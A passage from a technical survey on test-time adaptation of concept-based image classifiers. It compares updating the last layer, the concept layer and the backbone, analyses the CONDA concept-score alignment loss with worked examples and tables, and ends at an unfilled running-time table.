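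The proof requires the number of examples, n, to be greater than 10 · d_orth · log(2/δ), so that the sample covers the new directions, and smaller than d_src, so that it misses some of the old ones. With five new directions and a 95% guarantee, n must be at least 185 and the source must vary in at least 186 directions. The proof also assumes that the network has a single hidden unit.

An invented example with three input directions shows the mechanism. The correct outputs for one unit of input in each direction are 2, 2 and 4. The trained network has v = 1 and first-layer weights of 2, 2 and 0.5. The source data vary only in the first two directions, so the third weight is still at its random initial value. The target sample happens to contain the first and third directions but not the second.

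| Layers trained | v | First-layer weights | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2, 2, 0.5 | 2, 2, 0.5 |
| First layer | 1 | 2, 2, 4 | 2, 2, 4 |
| Both layers | 1.77 | 1.13, 2, 2.26 | 2, 3.54, 4 |

Training both layers fits the sample perfectly, but it changes v, which all the directions share. The weight for the missing direction stays at 2, so the output for that direction rises from 2 to 3.54. The theorem guarantees only that some error of this kind remains, not how large it is.

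### Retraining the last layer against misleading backgrounds

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) provides the most detailed evidence for updating the last layer. It examines whether networks that use the background to classify birds have also learned to recognise the birds.

For a network trained on photographs in which 95% of birds appeared on the expected background, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background was 73.8%. For a network whose training photographs had no exceptions, it was 38.4%. When the backgrounds of the test photographs were replaced with plain grey, both networks scored about 94%. As with misread scores in a concept-based classifier, the features contained the information about the bird, but the last layer gave the background too much weight.

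They then replaced the last layer with one trained on a small labelled set containing equal numbers of all four combinations. The lowest accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while the average fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background had been a useful clue for most birds. On CelebA, the lowest accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. A leading method that trains the entire network with group labels for every training image reached 91.4% on the birds and 88.9% on CelebA.

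Retraining the last layer helped much less against corruption. Retraining it on ordinary and stylised images together raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.8% to 40.7%, whereas a network trained on both sets from the start reached 45.7%. This fits the claim that the best layer depends on the shift.

A new last layer can use only the information that reaches it. Kirichenko and colleagues built composite images with a handwritten digit above a car or truck. When the digit predicted the vehicle perfectly throughout training, a new last layer could not reliably identify the vehicle. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) also observe that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. They significantly improved worst-group accuracy by retraining a classifier on features selected from all the layers. A concept-based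 classifier would fail in a similar way if its concept layer lacked concepts that the final layer needs.

### The missing evidence without labels

All of this evidence for updating the last layer comes from labelled images. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) points out that the method of Kirichenko and colleagues needs a set of images that the misleading feature does not affect. A deployed model has no such set, and for some output-level shifts no method could work without labels. CIFAR-Flip changes only the labels of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so without labels the target data look exactly like the source data. Swapping backgrounds does change the images, but an unlabelled image of a duck in a forest does not show whether the correct class depends on the bird or the trees.

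Lee and colleagues also ran tests without labels, but only on corruptions. They used MEMO, which makes altered copies of a test image, averages the network's predictions for them, and updates the network to lower the entropy of that average. They tried resetting the network after every image and updating it online. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Layers updated | CIFAR-10-C, reset | CIFAR-10-C, online | ImageNet-C, reset | ImageNet-C, online |
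|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 67.8 | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| First layer | 69.0 | 75.4 | 46.6 | 46.4 |
| All layers | 71.7 | 69.7 | 47.8 | 1.8 |
| Last layer | 67.9 | 67.8 | 46.5 | 46.5 |

With resets, updating all the layers was best on both datasets. Updating early layers was better only when updates accumulated, and on ImageNet-C only when the whole first block was updated, which reached 49.0%. Updating every layer online made the ImageNet-C model collapse, and *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* reports a similar collapse for a prompt-tuning method without resets. Freezing most of the network therefore seems to help mainly by limiting the damage from accumulated updates.

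Updating the last layer had almost no effect in any of the four settings. The argument predicts this for corruption. Lee and colleagues did not test unlabelled updates on Waterbirds, CelebA or CIFAR-Flip, so their experiments do not show whether updating the last layer without labels helps with the shifts for which it is supposed to be best.

### SHOT adapts the features and T3A adapts the classifier

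Other researchers have designed methods that adapt without labels and always update the same layers. Liang, Hu and Feng (2020), in *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?*, introduced SHOT, which freezes the classifier and updates the feature extractor. They reason that the classifier holds information about the source data, which are no longer available, and that it should still work on target images if their features come to resemble source features.

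SHOT's loss has three parts. One lowers the entropy of each prediction, and another spreads the predictions evenly over the classes so the network doesn't give every image the same answer. The third uses pseudo-labels. Suppose an image from the second of five classes gets probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Lowering the entropy alone would push it towards the first class. To choose the pseudo-labels, SHOT computes an average feature vector for each class, weighted by the predicted probabilities, and gives each image the class of the nearest average. It then recomputes the averages from these labels and reassigns the labels once. On Office-Home, which has 65 classes of objects in artworks, clip art, product pictures and photographs, SHOT reached 71.8% accuracy, compared with 67.6% for the best earlier method.

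*Test-Time Classifier Adjustment Module for Model-Agnostic Domain Generalization* (Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2021) introduces T3A, which instead changes only the last layer and leaves the feature extractor fixed. T3A treats each class's weights in that layer as a template, which the classifier compares with the feature vector. It starts a collection for each class with the original template, adds the new feature vectors that the original classifier assigns to that class, and removes vectors with uncertain predictions. The average of the collection becomes the new template, so T3A needs no gradients.

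*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) describes T3A as leaving the classifier weights unchanged and adjusting only the class prototypes. Both descriptions fit the same procedure, in which T3A uses the original weights to assign pseudo-labels and the class averages to make its final predictions.

Iwasawa and Matsuo compared both methods online on a ResNet-50. They also trained on confident pseudo-labels, updating either the whole network or just the classifier. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

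| Method | Part updated | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | none | 74.3 | 84.1 | 66.9 | 45.8 | 67.8 |
| SHOT | feature extractor | 61.6 | 84.8 | 68.0 | 34.6 | 62.3 |
| T3A | classifier | 76.0 | 85.1 | 68.2 | 44.6 | 68.5 |
| Pseudo-labels | whole network | 63.4 | 80.1 | 61.3 | 36.8 | 60.4 |
| Pseudo-labels | classifier | 73.3 | 84.7 | 66.4 | 47.0 | 67.9 |

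SHOT helped on PACS and OfficeHome, where the style of the images changes, for instance from photographs to sketches. It greatly hurt performance on VLCS, which combines photographs from four collections, and on TerraIncognita, which contains wildlife pictures from cameras in different places. One reason may be that SHOT favors predictions in which all classes are equally common. The test also did not allow SHOT's usual repeated passes over the whole target set.

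Comparing SHOT with T3A doesn't isolate the effect of the layer, because the methods also differ in how they learn. The two pseudo-label rows are a closer comparison, since they use the same kind of loss, and there too the classifier was safer to update. Safety was the main benefit of the classifier updates, as their average gains over no adaptation were only 0.7 points for T3A and 0.1 for pseudo-labels. Updating the last layer could help far more when labels were available. On VLCS, Iwasawa and Matsuo raised accuracy from 72.5% to 82.9% by fine-tuning it alone, compared with 84.7% for the whole network.

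Later tests gave similar results. Of the existing methods compared in *Adaptive Domain Generalization via Online Disagreement Minimization* (2022), including SHOT, only T3A improved accuracy on every dataset. In *BoTTA* (2025), SHOT was less accurate than the unadapted model on mixed CIFAR-10-C corruptions but beat the other methods on PACS. Performance depends on the settings as well as the layer. When Iwasawa and Matsuo chose the settings with labelled target data, Tent did about as well as T3A. *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) compared ten methods and concluded that good settings are very hard to choose in practice and that no method handled all the common shifts.

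### The pattern in CLIP

*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (June 2026) provides a more recent comparison, using a benchmark called TTABC. CLIP can classify images without a trained final layer. Its text encoder turns each class name into a vector, called the class prototype, and CLIP predicts the class whose prototype is most similar to the image's feature vector. TPS adapts these prototypes by learning one correction vector per class, while Tent, SAR and DeYO update the normalisation layers.

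| Method | Part updated | Corruptions (%) | Natural shifts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | none | 25.51 | 57.20 |
| Tent | normalisation layers | 26.94 | 57.55 |
| SAR | normalisation layers | 31.62 | 57.47 |
| DeYO | normalisation layers | 34.98 | 57.86 |
| TPS | class prototypes | 27.43 | 63.01 |

The natural shifts come from four variants of ImageNet, including sketches and artistic renderings. DeYO gained 9.5 points under corruption and less than one under natural shifts, while TPS gained 1.9 points under corruption and 5.8 under natural shifts. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* explains that normalisation layers control the scale of the values that corruption disturbs, while natural shifts keep the same classes, so the prototypes remain useful starting points.

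The part of the network a method updates explains only some of the difference in results. Tent and DeYO update the same kind of layer, but DeYO did 8 points better under corruption because it selects its evidence more carefully, and Tent did slightly worse than TPS. TPS also uses many altered copies of each image and keeps only the confident predictions. ZERO, which takes a vote over such copies and updates nothing, reached 60.93% on natural shifts, achieving almost two thirds of TPS's gain.

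These natural shifts also don't correspond to swapped backgrounds. Sketching a dog changes its appearance and removes concepts such as fur colour, but it doesn't make a feature that used to indicate "dog" indicate "cat". TTABC therefore shows that the best update varies with the shift, but it doesn't test misread scores directly.

### How far the evidence carries over to concept layers

Like a final layer, class prototypes give each class its own vector, which can be changed without changing the other classes' vectors. But a prototype acts directly on the feature vector φ(x), whereas the final layer of a concept-based classifier acts on concept scores. The nearest equivalent of a prototype is therefore a row of WC, which combines the final layer's weights for a class with the concept vectors. TPS can move a prototype in any direction in the d-dimensional feature space, but changing W can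 move a row of WC only within the span of the concept vectors, which covers at most 200 of 768 dimensions with the sizes used earlier. Moving the row in any other direction requires changing C, which usually affects several classes.

The comparison with early layers is even weaker. The first blocks that Lee and colleagues updated and the normalisation layers that DeYO updates are both inside the backbone, which stays frozen in a concept-based classifier. With no ReLU between C and W, the two combine into a single linear map, which would count as the last layer of an ordinary network. The experiments on corruption therefore support updating layers that CONDA leaves frozen. Updating C can correct the effect of noise only if a linear change to the backbone's output can undo it.

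## What each layer can repair in a linear concept classifier

Choi and colleagues leave to future work the question of how much lost accuracy adaptation can recover. Part of that question is which classifiers an update to C or to W can produce. We can answer this part with elementary linear algebra because C and W combine into a single linear map.

Let A be the L × d matrix that maps a feature vector directly to class scores, ignoring biases. Before adaptation, A = WC.

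### The reach of each update

Replacing W with W′ gives A = W′C, whose rows stay in the span of the original concept vectors for any W′. If a shift moves the useful information into directions orthogonal to all of these vectors, the concept scores contain none of it, so no W′ can recover it.

This limit depends on the directions of the concept vectors, not on their names. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, prove how closely a final layer on top of m random concept vectors can imitate a linear classifier with weight vector w. The expected squared error is at most

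λ_max (1 − m/d) ‖w‖²

where λ_max is the largest variance of the features in any direction. Once m reaches d, the error is zero. With 200 random vectors and 768 features, the bound is still 74% of its value for an empty bank. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, show that fewer vectors are enough if the features occupy only a subspace. The number of random vectors then has to match only the dimension of that subspace.

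Experiments support the theory. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) found that as the number of random concepts grew, models approached the accuracy achievable with the full features. On CIFAR-100, Schmalwasser and colleagues found that banks of meaningful concepts did only marginally better than random banks of the same size. A sparse final layer reduces the problem but does not remove it. When Srivastava and colleagues allowed an average of five concepts per class, a random bank reached 67.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 88.6% for their own bank. But on bird photographs with a ResNet-18 backbone, the random bank reached 68.9%, compared with 53.5% for Oikarinen and colleagues' label-free method.

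Replacing C with C′ gives A = WC′, and here the reach is much greater. Suppose that W has rank L, so no class's weights are a combination of the other classes' weights, and that concept vectors may have any length. Then every A is reachable. One solution is

C′ = W⁺A, with W⁺ = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹

W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W. The product WW⁺ is the identity matrix, so WC′ = A.

Both conditions can be relaxed for two classes. Only the difference between the two class scores affects the prediction, so the classes only need different weights. Requiring the concept vectors to have length one is also only a small restriction. If the weights are 2 and 1, the combined vector 2c₁ + c₂ has a length between 1 and 3 but can point in any direction. With a bias of zero, the direction alone determines the predictions.

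The solution C′ is not unique, because adding any matrix Z with WZ = 0 to it leaves all the class scores unchanged. With 200 concepts, 768 features and two classes, C contains 153,600 numbers and A only 1,536. If W has rank two, the concept bank can therefore change in 152,064 independent ways without affecting the class scores. A training objective that depends only on predictions has the same value for all of these banks.

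In a linear model, updating the concept layer can fit either a low-level shift or a concept-level shift. In the ReLU network of Lee and colleagues, by contrast, updating the first layer could not always fit changed outputs. Any argument for leaving the linear model's concept layer fixed under a concept-level shift must therefore depend on what the scores mean, what the model forgets and how good the training signal is, not on a lack of capacity.

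### Noise and swapped backgrounds in four features

An invented example with four features makes the difference concrete. Let e₁ be the vector with a 1 in the first position and zeros elsewhere, and define e₂, e₃ and e₄ in the same way. The concept vector for "water" is e₁ and the one for "webbed feet" is e₂, so the two concept scores are simply the first two features. Let y be 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. The model computes a single class score, with weights (2, 1) and no bias:

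class score = 2 × "water" + 1 × "webbed feet"

The classifier predicts "waterbird" if the class score is positive and "landbird" if it is negative. In the source data, waterbirds are always on water and landbirds always on land, so the features are (y, y, 0, 0). The class score is 3y, so every prediction is correct.

Now suppose that camera noise moves information about water into the third feature and information about feet into the fourth. The features become (0, 0, y, y), and both concept scores are zero for every image. Changing W can't help, because any weight times zero is zero, and a new bias would only assign all the images to one class. Changing the concept vectors to e₃ and e₄ restores both concept scores and the class score of 3y.

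The repair that works for the invertible corruptions Lee and colleagues considered also works for any shift that multiplies the feature vectors by an invertible matrix M. Setting C′ = CM⁻¹ restores the original concept scores, so they keep their meaning.

Swapping the backgrounds gives the features (−y, y, 0, 0). Both concept scores are accurate, but the class score is −2y + y = −y, so every prediction is wrong. Changing the final layer's weights to (0, 1) gives a class score of y, which makes every prediction correct and leaves the concept scores unchanged.

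Changing the concept layer can also make every prediction correct. If e₂ replaces e₁ as the vector for "water", the class score is 2y + y = 3y, but the "water" score now measures webbed feet. For a classifier that uses only feet, A = e₂ᵀ, and the general formula W⁺A gives the concept vectors 0.4e₂ and 0.2e₂. Both scores then measure webbed feet, and the "water" score is always twice the "webbed feet" score.

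The table compares these repairs with a third, which reverses the "water" vector. In the mixed data, each kind of bird appears equally often on water and on land.

| Model | Original backgrounds | Swapped backgrounds | Mixed backgrounds | "Water" score reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 100% | 0% | 50% | water |
| Weights (0, 1) | 100% | 100% | 100% | water |
| "Water" vector e₂ | 100% | 100% | 100% | webbed feet |
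| "Water" vector −e₁ | 0% | 100% | 50% | land |

The second and third rows have the same accuracy on all three datasets, but they differ when someone corrects a score by hand. For a waterbird standing on land, using e₂ as the "water" vector gives a "water" score of 1 and a class score of 3. If a person sees the land and corrects the "water" score to −1, the class score falls to −2 + 1 = −1, and the correct prediction, "waterbird", changes to "landbird". With the weights (0, 1), the "water" score is already −1 and has no influence on the class.

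The repair for noise is also ambiguous. Water and webbed feet always occur together in the noisy images, so assigning them the vectors e₄ and e₃ fits as well as assigning them e₃ and e₄, although the first assignment exchanges the two names. If the backgrounds are then swapped too, the features become (0, 0, −y, y), and the bank with the right names is always wrong because it gives −2y + y = −y. The bank with the exchanged names gives 2y − y = y, which is always right, so choosing the more accurate bank here would mean choosing the one with the wrong names.

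### Without a concept for webbed feet

Without "webbed feet", the bank contains only "water", with a weight of 2. As with the incomplete bank earlier, reversing the weight to −2 fits the swapped data but fails on the original backgrounds. When the backgrounds are mixed, the reversed classifier is right for only half of the images. The "water" score is accurate throughout, and the errors come from the rule that water indicates a landbird.

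CONDA learned weights of this kind on the Waterbirds images. Choi and colleagues found that land-related concepts contributed positively to "waterbird" after adaptation. They present this as a success because it reflects the correlations in the target data. It does reflect them, but to the extent that the adapted model relies on those correlations, it will make mistakes when waterbirds appear against water again.

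Updating the concept layer can also make up for the missing concept. With e₂ as the "water" vector, the class score is 2y on the original, swapped and mixed data. The classifier is now reliable, but its "water" concept measures webbed feet. Adding a residual concept could provide the same information without changing what "water" measures.

*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato et al., 2025) studies the same problem in models that learn both their concepts and their final layer from class labels. In one example, the model sees two handwritten digits and has to decide whether their sum is odd (1) or even (0). The training pairs are two even digits, two odd digits, or an odd digit followed by an even one. The model can learn to output 1 for an odd digit and 0 for an even one, and then subtract the second output from the first.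 This gives the correct answers for the training pairs, which are 0, 0 and 1 respectively. For an even digit followed by an odd one, which it has never seen, it gives −1 instead of 1.

They call this a joint reasoning shortcut. The model fits the training labels perfectly, but its concepts, its final layer or both differ from the intended ones. To rule it out, they require that each learned concept match one true concept and that the two layers together also predict correctly on unseen combinations. The classifier with a weight of −2 on "water" meets only the first requirement. Annotating the concepts would not fix it. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) likewise reports that concept supervision can produce accurate concepts without the correct rule.

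### Forgetting and wrong pseudo-labels

Changing the concept vectors to e₃ and e₄ repairs the classification of noisy images, but clean images, whose features are (y, y, 0, 0), then get concept scores of zero. If noisy and clean images alternate, each repair undoes the previous one. The vectors e₁ + e₃ and e₂ + e₄ would handle both, but nothing in a batch of noisy images favours keeping e₁ and e₂. Final-layer updates can also cause forgetting, as the weight of −2 does. However, leaving C unchanged preserves the concept scores, so a later change of weights can still use them.

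Updating the concept layer can change A in many ways, which also makes the layer vulnerable to bad labels. If a batch has no more images than there are features, and the feature vectors are linearly independent, then for any set of labels, right or wrong, some A reproduces them on that batch, and updating C can produce that A. The Waterbirds batches contain 32 images with 768 features each, far more features than the concept layer needs to fit mistaken pseudo-labels. The final layer can also fit any labels if the images' concept score vectors are linearly independent, which requires at least as many concepts as images. A bank of 200 concepts could meet this condition for a batch of 32, but not for the batches of 512 used with CIFAR-100.

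Choi and colleagues tested the full CONDA procedure with true labels in place of pseudo-labels. Accuracy on the corrupted CIFAR-100 images rose from 53.9% to 97.3%, compared with the 66.0% that the same type of model reached on clean images before adaptation. The model was tested on the same images whose labels it had adapted to, so the result shows how well it can fit labels, not how well it recognises corrupted images. On Waterbirds, accuracy rose from 60.7% to 95.4%. The two predictors that normally supply the pseudo-labels for Waterbirds average only 61% and 54% accuracy.

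This casts doubt on another of their conclusions, that failures under a concept-level shift need a change in the final layer. They drew it from a test on Waterbirds in which they updated only the concept layer, with a weak penalty on changes to it, and the lower of the two class accuracies fell almost to zero. But in the example above, a concept layer can fit the swapped backgrounds, and nothing in the linear model rules this out for real images. The drop in accuracy is more likely due to the pseudo-labels and the alignment objective, which pulls the concept scores of target images towards those of the source data even when the concepts in the images have changed.

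### Faithful and unfaithful repairs

A repair is faithful if each concept score still tracks the concept it is named after on the target data. Schmalwasser and colleagues define the faithfulness of a concept layer similarly, as the smallest possible expected error between its scores and the true concepts on the task's data. Bortolotti and colleagues allow concepts to swap places, because their concepts have no names until someone matches them to annotations. In a deployed classifier, the concepts already have names, so swapping "water" and "webbed feet" makes the explanations false. He and colleagues require the adaptation of a concept bottleneck model to preserve the accuracy of its concept predictions, since the model infers the class from them.

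Schmalwasser and colleagues measured how much class accuracy can hide errors in the concept layer. They used synthetic images of single objects, such as a red striped square, for which they knew every true concept and the correct rule for combining concepts into 36 classes. They built concept layers from different sources and tested each one twice, once with a final layer trained on its scores and once with a final layer fixed to the correct rule.

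| Source of the concept layer | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, trained final layer | Class accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples from the task itself | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Visually different examples | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| CLIP's ratings | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| An object detector's labels | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained final layers were almost perfect in every case because they had learned to compensate for wrong concept scores. With the correct rule, the model built from the detector's labels did little better than the 3% expected from guessing. Its high concept accuracy is probably misleading, since most concepts are absent from any one image, and a detector that misses nearly every concept present is still right about the absent ones.

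Setting the final layer to the correct rule and measuring accuracy reveals errors only in the concepts that the rule uses. In the bird example, the correct rule uses webbed feet, not water, so the classifier would still be 100% accurate if its "water" score measured feet instead. Detecting that error requires comparing the "water" score with whether the pictures show water.

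## Adapting the concept layer by aligning concept scores

Very different concept banks can give the same class scores, so a method that updates the concept layer needs a criterion besides the predictions to choose among them. CONDA uses concept-score alignment, which changes the concept bank C so that target images of each class get concept scores similar to those of source images of the same class.

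### From one batch to the next

CONDA starts with the source model's C, W and b, and with random values for the residual concepts. Choi and colleagues shuffle the target images, split them into batches of a fixed size, and repeat six steps for each batch:

1. Give every image a pseudo-label.
2. Update C by concept-score alignment.
3. Update W and b.
4. Update the residual concepts and their weights.
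5. Predict the class of every image in the batch.
6. Keep the updated parameters as the starting point for the next batch.

Each update leaves all other parameters fixed and takes 20 gradient steps, or 50 on MetaShift. Alignment doesn't involve the final layer, so it cannot correct W or b. Updating them afterwards lets the final layer compensate for any remaining mismatch.

### Pseudo-labels from the backbone

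Choi and colleagues take pseudo-labels from two classifiers that work directly on the backbone's feature vector φ(x), because the shift has often made the concept-based classifier's own predictions unreliable. The first is a zero-shot predictor, which uses class prototypes made from the phrase "A photo of" followed by the class name. For the tissue slides, they wrote five longer descriptions per class. The second is a linear classifier, which they trained on labelled source images before deployment. The pseudo-label comes from whichever predictor is more confident.

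For example, if the zero-shot predictor gives "waterbird" 60% and the linear classifier gives "landbird" 90%, the pseudo-label is "landbird". This rule works well only if more confident predictions are more likely to be correct. A linear classifier whose training images showed waterbirds only on water may label a duck in a forest "landbird" with high confidence.

The backbone and both predictors stay frozen, so an image's pseudo-label does not depend on how earlier batches have changed the model. The pseudo-labels therefore cannot improve or get worse during adaptation, whereas Tent's predictions can get worse.

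### Measuring how far an image is from each class

Aligning concept scores requires two statistics for each class y, computed before the source data become unavailable. The mean μ_y gives the average score on each concept. The covariance matrix Σ_y describes how much each score varies within the class and which scores rise and fall together.

For a target image x, CONDA then computes the squared Mahalanobis distance to each class:

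D_y(x) = (Cφ(x) − μ_y)ᵀ Σ_y⁻¹ (Cφ(x) − μ_y)

If the scores vary independently, this distance is the sum of the squared differences from the class mean, each divided by the variance of that concept. A difference of 0.2 counts for less if the concept's scores vary widely. If two concepts such as "lake" and "waves" usually occur together, an image that scores high on one and low on the other has a larger distance.

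The loss for an image with pseudo-label ŷ is

ℓ(x) = log [ D_ŷ(x) / (mean of D_y(x) over the other classes) ]

The loss falls when the image's concept scores move closer to the pseudo-labelled class or further from the other classes. CONDA averages this loss over the batch and adds the Frobenius penalty, which discourages large changes to C. It then takes gradient steps to reduce the sum.

### An example with two concepts

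Suppose source waterbirds average 0.8 on "water" and 0.6 on "webbed feet", and landbirds average 0.2 on both. In both classes, the standard deviation is 0.1 for "water" and 0.2 for "webbed feet", and the two scores vary independently.

A noisy photograph of a duck on a lake scores 0.6 on "water" and 0.4 on "webbed feet", and its pseudo-label is "waterbird". The distances are

- to waterbirds: (−0.2/0.1)² + (−0.2/0.2)² = 4 + 1 = 5
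- to landbirds: (0.4/0.1)² + (0.2/0.2)² = 16 + 1 = 17

and the loss is log(5/17) = −1.22. Its gradient with respect to the two scores is −12.7 for "water" and −2.6 for "webbed feet", so a gradient step raises both scores, and "water" much more. If φ(x) has length one and the step size is 0.01, the scores become 0.73 and 0.43. The distances are then 1.3 and 29.1, and the loss is −3.11. (This ignores the Frobenius penalty.)

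The step changes the scores indirectly, by adding a multiple of φ(x) to each concept vector, 0.127φ(x) for "water" and 0.026φ(x) for "webbed feet". Other images with similar feature vectors therefore get higher scores too. The update from the first batch of 32 Waterbirds images can move the concept vectors in at most 32 independent directions in the 768-dimensional feature space.

Because the distances depend on every concept score, alignment can distinguish between concept banks that give identical predictions. For example, a bank that exchanged the vectors for "water" and "webbed feet" would give waterbirds average scores of 0.6 and 0.8 on these concepts, instead of 0.8 and 0.6. Alignment cannot detect such an exchange if the two concepts have the same statistics in every class.

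The loss keeps falling after the target scores match the source scores. The average squared distance of source images from their own class mean equals the number of concepts, which is 2 here, but a single step already brought the duck's squared distance to 1.3. The loss has no lower limit as this distance approaches zero. Minimising it completely would give every waterbird the same "water" score, however much water was in the picture. Only the Frobenius penalty and the limited number of steps prevent this.

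### The origin of the loss in CAFA

Choi and colleagues adapted the loss from class-aware feature alignment, which Jung, Lee and colleagues (2022) introduced in *CAFA* for ordinary networks. CAFA compares feature vectors instead of concept scores, and it updates the same parameters as Tent. It takes pseudo-labels from the network's own predictions, and Jung and colleagues describe this as a weakness, particularly early in adaptation.

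The CAFA paper compares its method with simpler kinds of alignment. One matches the mean and covariance of all target features to those of all source features, regardless of class. Another pulls each image towards its pseudo-labelled class but doesn't push it away from other classes. The table gives the error in per cent.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 29.1 | 82.0 | 53.8 |
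| Fresh normalisation statistics only | 15.6 | 68.5 | 52.7 |
| Alignment without classes | 19.1 | 72.4 | 55.4 |
| Pull towards own class | 13.0 | 59.1 | 49.5 |
| Pull towards own class, push from others (CAFA) | 12.1 | 55.2 | 48.3 |

Alignment without classes did worse than refreshing the normalisation statistics on all three datasets. Jung and colleagues found that it brought images closer to their own class but also closer to the wrong ones. Most of CAFA's advantage over the refreshed network came from the pull towards the right class, and the push away from the wrong classes added between 0.9 and 3.9 points. CONDA leaves the backbone frozen, so it cannot benefit from fresh normalisation statistics, and only the gains beyond the second row are relevant to it.

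CONDA's loss differs from CAFA's in a small way that may matter. CAFA divides D_ŷ by the sum of the distances to all the classes, including the pseudo-labelled one, whereas CONDA divides it by the mean distance to the other classes. If r is the ratio of D_ŷ to that mean, then in a two-class task CAFA's gradient for an image equals CONDA's multiplied by 1/(1 + r). This factor is 0.77 for the noisy duck and 0.1 for an image nine times as far from its pseudo-labelled class as from the other class. The pseudo-label of such a distant image is more likely to be wrong, so CAFA's smaller gradient limits the harm from errors, while CONDA gives the image full weight. With 100 classes, the factor is 99/(99 + r) and the difference almost disappears, but three of the five datasets used with CONDA have only two classes.

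### Gaussian classes and invertible covariances

Choi and colleagues model the concept scores of each class as a multivariate Gaussian, which a mean and a covariance matrix describe completely. The Mahalanobis distance can be computed for any distribution, but it may be misleading if the scores are not Gaussian. If source waterbirds form two groups, such as ducks on lakes and gulls on beaches, their mean lies between the groups, and alignment pulls both groups towards concept scores that few real images have.

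Jung and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect Gaussian features. If every class is Gaussian with the same covariance, the probability of each class given the features has the form of a linear classifier followed by a softmax, which is how most networks end. But this argument shows only that Gaussian classes would suit such a classifier, not that training one produces them. It also assumes a shared covariance matrix, while CAFA and CONDA use a separate matrix for each class.

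How well features fit a Gaussian depends on the backbone. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) examined image classifiers trained on ImageNet. In SwinV2-B, the lengths of the feature vectors varied far more within each class than they would under a Gaussian, and extreme values were too common. In a vision transformer trained with a different recipe, the features roughly fit a Gaussian. Scaling every feature vector to length one brought the features of the poorly fitting models closer to a Gaussian.

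CONDA's experiments use CLIP and related models. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Backpropagation-Free Test-Time Adaptation via Probabilistic Gaussian Alignment*, cite several studies in which Gaussians approximated CLIP's features well, but concede their own Gaussian model may not capture classes whose features form several clusters. Concept scores are a linear function of the features, so if a class's features are Gaussian, its concept scores are too.

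The distance also requires the inverse of each class's covariance matrix. With m concepts, this inverse exists only if the class has more than m source images and no concept's score is an exact linear combination of the others. The second condition rules out any bank with more concepts than features. The largest bank of Oikarinen and colleagues, with 4,505 concepts for ImageNet, meets neither condition, since ImageNet has about 1,200 training images per class and the backbones used with CONDA have at most 768 features.

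Each class needs well over the minimum number of images. For Gaussian data, a covariance matrix estimated from n images makes squared distances too large on average, by a factor of about n/(n − m − 2). With m = 170 concepts, the factor is 1.2 for a class with 1,000 source images and 7.1 for one with 200. The factor cancels out of the loss if all classes have the same number of images, as in CIFAR-100. Otherwise, rare classes appear too far away.

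Zhang and colleagues address this problem by adding a multiple of the identity matrix to the covariance before inverting it, so that no direction has a variance near zero. When they updated the covariance without a store of confident images to estimate it from, the estimate was bad enough that accuracy on ImageNet-C fell from 25.5% to 9.6%. With the store and updated class means, accuracy rose to 28.6%. Another option is to use one covariance matrix for all classes, which can be estimated from many more images. In CAFA, this raised the error by less than one point on each of three datasets.

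### Class frequencies and stored statistics

Choi and colleagues again assume that class frequencies stay about the same. The loss doesn't use these frequencies directly, since it compares each image with its own class, but all classes share one concept bank. If 80% of the images in a batch are waterbirds, the average loss mostly reflects how well C fits waterbirds, and C may fit landbirds poorly. The source model's biases may also be wrong for the new frequencies.

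Choi and colleagues shuffled the target images, so every batch had a similar mix of classes, but a real stream might contain hundreds of waterbirds in a row. Jung and colleagues simulated such streams on CIFAR-10-C, where the mix gradually moved from the first class to the last. Between the mildest and most extreme imbalance, CAFA's error rose from 13.3% to 17.6%, while Tent's rose from 14.9% to 26.0%. The error without adaptation was 29.1%. Jung and colleagues suggest that CAFA's fixed source statistics keep the network from drifting. CONDA also uses fixed source statistics, but nobody has published a similar test of it.

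Unlike Tent, this approach needs statistics from the source data. With m concepts, each class needs m numbers for its mean and m(m + 1)/2 for its covariance matrix, which is symmetric. For 100 concepts, that is 5,150 numbers per class. With 170 concepts and 100 classes, the total is about 1.5 million, ten times as many numbers as in C, W and b together. The statistics can be estimated from part of the source dataset. Jung and colleagues found that 5% of the training images gave CAFA good statistics on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

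Someone who downloads a concept-based classifier without its source statistics cannot use concept-score alignment. Zhang and colleagues avoid storing source statistics by starting from CLIP's text vectors and estimating each class's statistics from the most confident target images. This works for classifying features, but it would not help CONDA restore the original concept scores, because statistics from noisy images describe the disturbed scores.

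### Running time

For each image and gradient step, computing the concept scores takes about 2md operations, and computing the distances takes about 2Lm². With 170 concepts, 768 features and 100 classes, the distances account for about 96% of these operations, but with two classes the share falls to less than a third.

Choi and colleagues measured running times on a server with four Nvidia A100 graphics processors, using banks built from example images, 20 gradient steps per update and five residual concepts. The table gives the average seconds per batch.

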